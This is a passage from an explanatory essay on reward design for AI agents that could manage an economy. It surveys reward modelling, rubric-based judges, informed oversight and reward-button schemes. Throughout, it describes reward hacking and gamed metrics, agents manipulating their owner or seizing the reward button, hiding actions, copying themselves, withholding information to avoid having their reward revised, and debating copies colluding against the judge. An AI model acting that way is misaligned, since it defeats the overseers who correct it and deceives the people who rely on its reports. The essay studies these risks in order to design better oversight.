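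They also asked a language model to write the reward directly. Giving it an extremely detailed description of the aims often produced no better a reward than giving it none. Using a description to answer comparisons usually worked better. For one of the insulin goals, this raised the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 0.27 to 0.85, but for one of the traffic goals it did worse than writing the reward directly.

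Of these methods, this one comes closest to what an economy needs, but two of the four conditions remain untested. No people answered the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't know whether people can sensibly judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. They also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, because this would have been expensive, so nobody knows the regret. A reward can rank recorded runs well and still be wrong in a case that an agent finds.

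Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give a formula for the number of questions. With $n$ terms in the reward, it grows in proportion to

$$n \log \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the size of the range in which the weights could lie and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. If $R$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, 10 terms take about 100 questions and 31 terms take about 360. This is slow growth. But the paper has no experiments, and its procedure permanently rules out any weights that conflict with an answer. If a person answered each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting through 100 questions without ruling out the true weights would be about 0.6%. A practical version would have to allow for mistakes and ask more questions.

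An earlier step in the same framework is riskier. To reduce the measurement needed, Shi and Knox let the designer replace an outcome with its causes. For an economy, this could mean rewarding investment instead of the consumption it leads to later. The same confusion of means and ends made an agent in the growth model invest everything.

| Method | Evidence on regret | Human judgements | Difficulty of each judgement | Trials or planning |
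|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-conquer | Low in small environments | One reward per environment | Manageable when few features are present | After each adjustment |
| Active inverse reward design | Low with simulated answers | 20 questions | Untested on people | One policy per candidate reward |
| Assisted reward design | Low with simulated designers | One reward per proposed environment | Experts managed it for a simulated car | Every candidate in every environment |
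| Inference from the existing world | High for anything people's actions never affected | None | None | A model of past behaviour |
| Comparing imagined outcomes | Not measured | 1,000 to 2,000 | Untested on people | None |

Designers can compare outcomes without predicting what the agent will do only if their list of outcomes is complete. With a complete list and the right weights, they would approve of whatever the agent did, even if it surprised them. But suppose the pandemic reward counts only infections, hospital capacity and the strictness of the rules. It then gives the same score to a lockdown that closes schools and an equally strict one that closes bars, if both have the same effect on infections and hospitals. Comparing those three quantities wouldn't show that schools are missing from the list, but a designer who watched a simulation might notice the empty schools.

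### Whether an economy comes apart

Divide-and-conquer design works best when each environment leaves out some of what matters. A designer can leave grass out of a grid world, but every country has prices, jobs and public spending, so she would have to divide up her judgements instead. She can value the parts of an economy separately even if they affect one another in complicated ways. For example, she can decide how much unemployment she would accept to avoid a point of inflation without knowing what causes either, then leave the agent to plan for the whole economy.

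This works only if the reward scores things she values for their own sake. A fitted proxy, such as the central bank's loss function, is harder to divide into smaller pieces because the right weight for each term depends on how everything else works.

The things people value can also interact. The objective in *The AI Economist* multiplies production by equality. If equality is 0.5, raising it to 0.6 is worth giving up 17 units of production when production is 100, and 33 units when it is 200. A designer who worked out a fixed trade-off in the poorer economy would get the richer one wrong. Taking logarithms solves the problem by turning the product into a sum, but she has to know about the interaction first. If any two of 31 indicators might interact, the number of weights rises from 31 to 496, and the same rough formula gives about 7,700 questions instead of 360. A large panel could answer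 that many, but its members might not be able to say how much more loneliness matters when the air is clean.

A government could also divide the agent, giving each agency its own agent with a simple reward. Suppose income tax takes 30% of any extra earnings, the housing agency withdraws its benefit at a rate of 40% as earnings rise, and the childcare agency withdraws its own at 35%. Each rate might be the best its agency can choose while the other two stay fixed, but together they take £105 from every extra £100 a parent earns. This mistake is easy to find by adding up the three rates. Effects that pass through wages and rents are much harder to spot, and *The AI Economist* found effects of that kind by running the whole simulated economy at once.

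## Rewards learned from human judgement and revised in use

The reward may not need to be finished before the agent starts work, though the methods for dividing up reward design still aim for that. A finance minister might recognise a good budget even if she couldn't write a formula for one. An agent could learn from her judgements and keep learning as she changed her mind.

### Learning the reward from feedback

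*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach called reward modelling. A person scores or compares some of an agent's results, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements. The agent trains on the predictions, so a few human judgements can cover a great deal of behaviour. The person keeps judging throughout, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. In one experiment with an Atari game, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The score the model gave the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game fell sharply.

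The approach assumes that a program can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback, and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed route with a pencil. Judging results also means people don't have to decide which steps deserve credit, a decision many designers of the hungry creature's reward got wrong.

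Leike and colleagues concede that judging an answer may be no easier than producing one when the answer is just yes or no. Someone who can't work out whether to raise the sales tax can't tell whether "yes" is the right answer either. Leike and colleagues think asking for an explanation makes judging easier than answering again, because checking an argument is usually easier than thinking of it.

But their assumption is about outcomes, and a budget has no outcomes yet when the agent proposes it. The minister can either judge the proposal by predicting its effects, or wait and judge the actual effects.

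### Assistants for the judge

Some outcomes are too technical, too large or too slow for people to judge unaided. Leike and colleagues therefore propose recursive reward modelling, in which people train agents on simpler tasks and then use them to help judge a more capable agent. To train an agent to write novels, for example, a person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants with ordinary reward modelling.

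Suppose a planning agent proposes to abolish income tax on the first £20,000 of earnings and replace the revenue with a yearly tax on land. The minister's assistants could divide up the evaluation like this:

| What the assistant does | What its trainers can check it against | When they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the 600-page proposal | The proposal | At once |
| Works out the cost if nobody changes their behaviour | Tax records | Within days |
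| Lists the households that would lose money | Tax and land records | Within weeks |
| Looks for ways to avoid the land tax | The opinions of tax lawyers | Within weeks, but incompletely |
| Forecasts rents, wages and building | What happens afterwards | After years |
| Looks for effects that the other assistants missed | Whatever critics have thought of | Never completely |

The summary, the costing and the list of losers would help a lot, because a minister can't work through millions of tax records, and people could train these assistants on many past examples with known answers. The assistant that forecasts rents and wages is, in effect, doing the job of the missing simulator, and until the years have passed, judging its forecast is no easier than making one. The trainers could mark it on past reforms, but the Lucas critique applies to a tax as new as this one.

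The list of checks also has to be complete. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the outcome, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest training one agent to propose the list and another to point out anything missing from it.

They do not settle whether errors build up from one level to the next. If six assistants are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all six are right about 74% of the time. A planning agent that searches for high ratings makes this worse. Suppose one proposal in a thousand has a flaw that every assistant misses and that makes it look better than any sound proposal. An agent that submits the highest-rated of 1,000 proposals will choose a flawed one about 63% of the time, rising to about 99% with 5,000 proposals.

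People also find it hard to tell when an assistant is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how well people answered 122 hard questions with and without an AI model's help. Help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The help did no measurable harm overall, but when the AI was wrong, people adopted its answer more often than not.

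### A judge who is smarter than the agent

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a version of the problem, called reward engineering, in which the evaluator is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions and can spend as long as necessary on each piece of behaviour. The designer has to use this evaluator to design a reward that the agent maximises by behaving well.

Even an evaluator smarter than the agent can misjudge its work. Suppose the agent has to draw an original picture, and it copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needed to look at only one picture, but the evaluator would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. The evaluator could inspect the agent's computation, or the designer could train the agent to explain its choices. But an agent rewarded for higher ratings has a reason to leave anything that would lower them out of its explanation.

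Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from a website about AI alignment, gives a starker example. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The designer wants strings of digits that the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The agent can know which input it used. An evaluator that sees only the string, however clever, can't tell whether the input began with 111, so it has to give good and bad strings the same reward.

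A milder version of this could occur in tax law. An agent could draft a thousand pages that include an exemption worded so that only one company qualifies. The agent would know which one, while the evaluator would have to test the wording against every company in the country. That is slow, but an evaluator with enough assistants might manage it. A real finance minister would probably lack the advantage that Christiano's problem gives the evaluator, because she would want a planning agent for its better understanding of the economy.

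### Rubrics and model judges

By 2026, developers were using rubrics to train language models on open-ended tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and another language model judges whether the answer meets each one. When every criterion describes something the answer should have, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for tax proposals gives 3 points for a full costing, 3 for naming the groups that would lose, 2 for a plan to prevent avoidance and 2 for a timetable. A proposal with everything except the list of losers scores 0.7. Unlike a reward model, a rubric is something a minister can read and argue with.

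Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains on such a reward. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. The team looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and measured how often the whole panel rejected the credit:

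| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, from early to late in training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong, throughout training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted something that was only roughly on topic.

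A stronger judge applied the rubrics more accurately, but the rubrics were incomplete. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred those the model gave before training. Training had made its answers more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this kind of loss in qualities that a reward omits.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

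$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. An agent can learn to increase the bias, for example by writing at greater length or flattering the reader.

Developers have several partial remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. To detect hacking, it looks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the stronger judge is "not ground truth". Exploiting a weakness that both judges shared would raise both scores, so the gap would not reveal it.

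Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. When the weak judge was used for training, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's marks peaked, while the weak judge's marks kept rising. A minister with no better judge could use a sign like this to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric was right.

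How closely model judges match people depends on what they are rating, even before any agent is trained to score well with them. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On task quality, agreement between the models and people was 88% of the agreement among people. On two more subjective scales, it was 58% and 66%.

Law is closer to economic policy, because experts often disagree about what makes a good answer. In a small study of European human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate how comprehensive each answer was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 and the people only 0.09. Each model's marks correlated only weakly with the average human mark (0.16 to 0.33), so agreement among models is poor evidence that they are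 right. Some of the weakness probably lies in the human marks, because little could correlate strongly with the average of three people who barely agree. People's ratings of simulated care robots, made from video, were similarly unreliable.

*BenGER* (2026) found that a model's marks for answers to German legal problems averaged within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' marks. The highest and lowest human marks for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average, so the model was well within the range of expert opinion. But one model judge passed a test for replacing an expert on human-written answers and failed it on AI-written ones, which are the kind an agent produces in training.

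Economists can agree fairly well when the criteria are narrow. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts in economics or quantitative social science graded 280 AI-run research projects on feasibility, the credibility of their causal claims, and consistency. Their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A minister could reasonably use such a rubric to reject badly argued proposals. Whether a land tax is a good idea also depends on values, and the models are a less reliable substitute for people on questions of values.

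### Rewarding results instead of proposals

Judging proposals in advance also prevents an agent from discovering strategies that its judges fail to appreciate, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They would instead base rewards on measured consequences, such as whether someone enjoyed eating a cake, rather than on an expert's guess from the recipe. Many other signals are available, including profits, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and economic indicators.

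A general-purpose agent couldn't rely on a single measurement for its reward, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine several to suit the user's goal. If a user wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response. They suggest that if an agent built to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward could change before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

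A government could try to learn the weights on its indicators this way, instead of waiting for experts to agree on them. But if the public gave one overall satisfaction score each quarter, a five-year term would yield 20 scores, too few to determine the weights of 31 indicators even if every score were exact. Separate scores for each region would help, although people might still blame the agent for a world recession. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of real-world trials may act as a "natural brake" on AI systems that improve themselves. In an economy, that slowness would also delay corrections to the reward.

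Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent would raise its reward signals in ways the user doesn't want. A fitness agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. User feedback is also a signal, and the agent could raise it by pressuring the user. Byrnes argues that adjusting how the signals are combined doesn't help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

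Byrnes accepts that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward works well now and will for a while. It fails once an agent can foresee a correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. A correction also comes too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward.

The snake-pit argument depends on how capable the agent is and how much it controls. Inflation targeting, for example, has been fairly safe partly because central banks control so little. But an agent doesn't have to be superhuman to game its reward in milder ways. An agent that ran job-training schemes could cut measured unemployment by enrolling everyone who was out of work, and public satisfaction might rise when the lower figure was reported.

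### The reward button

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, nevertheless argues that rewarding results could automate the economy, at least for a time. In the example, an agent's owner connects its reward to a physical button. She gives the agent a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. Before pressing it, she waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking or any other "funny business". She alone decides what counts as funny business, so the agent should ask in advance if it is unsure. She doesn't need to know how to write a reward function or judge a business plan.

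Byrnes made the same argument in response to Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which pointed out that it is hard to train an agent on results that take a long time to arrive. Byrnes replied that people reached the Moon without millions of practice attempts. He argued that a few presses of the reward button would be enough to make a sufficiently capable agent want more, and it could then plan how to get them. The owner therefore needs much less foresight, provided the agent understands the economy well.

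The argument assumes that the agent can't yet steal the button or manipulate its owner. Byrnes expects more capable agents to do both, so he calls the scheme "a terrible plan".

Automating the economy in this sense means doing the work of companies. A company's bank balance measures its success, and courts, regulators and newspapers can expose harm. Since a country has no equivalent balance, someone still has to decide what would earn a press. Some harms would also escape every owner's checks. For example, the extra boats on the overfished lake may not have broken any law.

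Suppose a minister rewards an agent by pressing a button if the country's growth averages more than 2% over four years. Without the agent, growth would average 2%, and it varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year. An agent that does nothing is rewarded half the time, and one that adds half a percentage point to annual growth is rewarded about 69% of the time. The minister learns little from the result about whether the agent helped, but an agent that plans ahead still has a reason to raise growth.

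Delay does more harm because the minister cannot see what happens after the deadline. Cutting road maintenance could free money for more productive uses before the press, and the roads would fail afterwards. The minister could wait longer, but the effects of a change to schools can take decades to appear, and the agent would be running the country in the meantime. The scheme meets one of the four conditions for scaling, since it needs very few human judgements, but each one has to cover everything that happened in a country for years.

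A button can also penalize a disaster no more than an ordinary failure. Suppose a cautious policy has a 60% chance of getting the minister to press the button. A risky policy has a 10% chance of destroying the country's fisheries, in which case she won't press it, and otherwise has an 80% chance of getting her to press it. The risky policy's overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the agent chooses it, and withholding the reward afterwards doesn't restore the fisheries. The minister could add penalties that grow with the damage, but she would then have to decide in advance how bad each disaster is, which means writing a reward function again.

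An agent that runs an economy can influence its judge without taking control of the reward button. It could time a boom for the year of the decision, cut funding for statistics that make it look bad, or spend generously in the minister's constituency. Byrnes considers having two copies of an agent argue for and against a plan, with the judge pressing the button for the more convincing one. This might expose some tricks, but both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate against the judge.

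### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The button's owner never lists what counts as funny business, and people often make agreements that leave such things unspecified. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what someone receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

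People leave gaps in contracts because they can't think of everything, because drafting costs time and money, and because courts can't verify some of the things that matter. They also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to have a judge settle any dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in reward design and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A designer who accepts this has to think about both what to put in the reward and what happens in cases it doesn't cover.

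Contract theory suggests that it is sometimes better to tie pay less closely to what can be measured. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. This advice applies only partly to AI, because a teacher on a fixed salary probably still cares about the pupils, while an agent with a fixed reward has no reason to do anything. Reducing the agent's reward for production would help only if it also had some reward, even an unreliable one, for things that are harder to measure.

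Another remedy is to base the agent's reward on the overall result, as if it owned the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the reward for a program that labels photographs could also depend on the company's advertising revenue and bad publicity, so that an offensive label would lower the reward. This is promising for a company because profit captures much of what its owners want. An agent that sets taxes would need a reward based on national welfare, and nobody knows how to write one.

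The gaps in a contract are filled mostly from outside it. Suppose a worker is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because they know from living among other people that breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

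Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the robot would have to predict what the community would condemn in each situation and treat that as a penalty. They don't recommend programming in a list of norms, because the right action varies too much. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, people may not care about the vase unless it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems would also need special legal institutions to settle unclear cases.

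Language models make such predictions more feasible than they were in 2018, because the models learn from a huge amount of writing about how people should behave. But language models used as judges matched people less well on subjective questions, and questions about norms are often subjective. An agent penalized for predicted condemnation might also prefer harms that nobody would notice.

### Steering by cautious revision

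Governments already steer economies without a simulator or a complete reward function. They can change a tax a little, see what happens and revise it, and perhaps an AI agent could do the same. Tax laws have gaps, as contracts do, but this approach can work for governments partly because officials interpret the laws, courts settle disputes, and people who lose out can complain and vote.

Small steps limit the damage from mistakes, but they take a long time. Suppose a tax rate is 10 percentage points too low, and the loss each year is the square of its distance from the best rate. The effects of each change take two years to appear, so a government continues for two years after reaching the best rate before it notices:

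| Change each year | Years to reach the best rate | Total loss on the way | Overshoot | Yearly loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 285 | 2 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 2 | 25 | 10 points | 100 |

The cautious government avoids the large overshoot but loses more than ten times as much on the way. Its example is good evidence that people can manage an economy tolerably without a near-optimal reward function, but not that they can write one. Caution works only if the steps can be reversed. A government can restore last year's tax rate, but it can't restore an extinct species or quickly regain the trust of investors whose property it has seized.

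An AI agent could take equally small steps while people revised its reward every year. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis supports this if the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions. But the agent would not automatically make up for omissions in the reward. If the reward left out pensioners, for example, the agent would count a cut to their heating allowance only as a saving, where an official might hesitate to make it.

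The agent might also have an interest in preventing people from revising its reward. When circumstances change, someone who benefits from an old contract can demand payment before accepting a new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an agent that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the old one. A finance ministry that relied on the agent for its forecasts would struggle to notice that information was missing.

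Making the agent uncertain about its reward could help, but not if the agent overestimates its designer's skill. A simpler precaution is to keep the agent out of its own evaluation. The ministry could have people collect the statistics, make independent forecasts and decide when to change the reward. This would make the agent slower and more expensive to use, but the minister would have a better chance of discovering that her reward was wrong while she could still change it.
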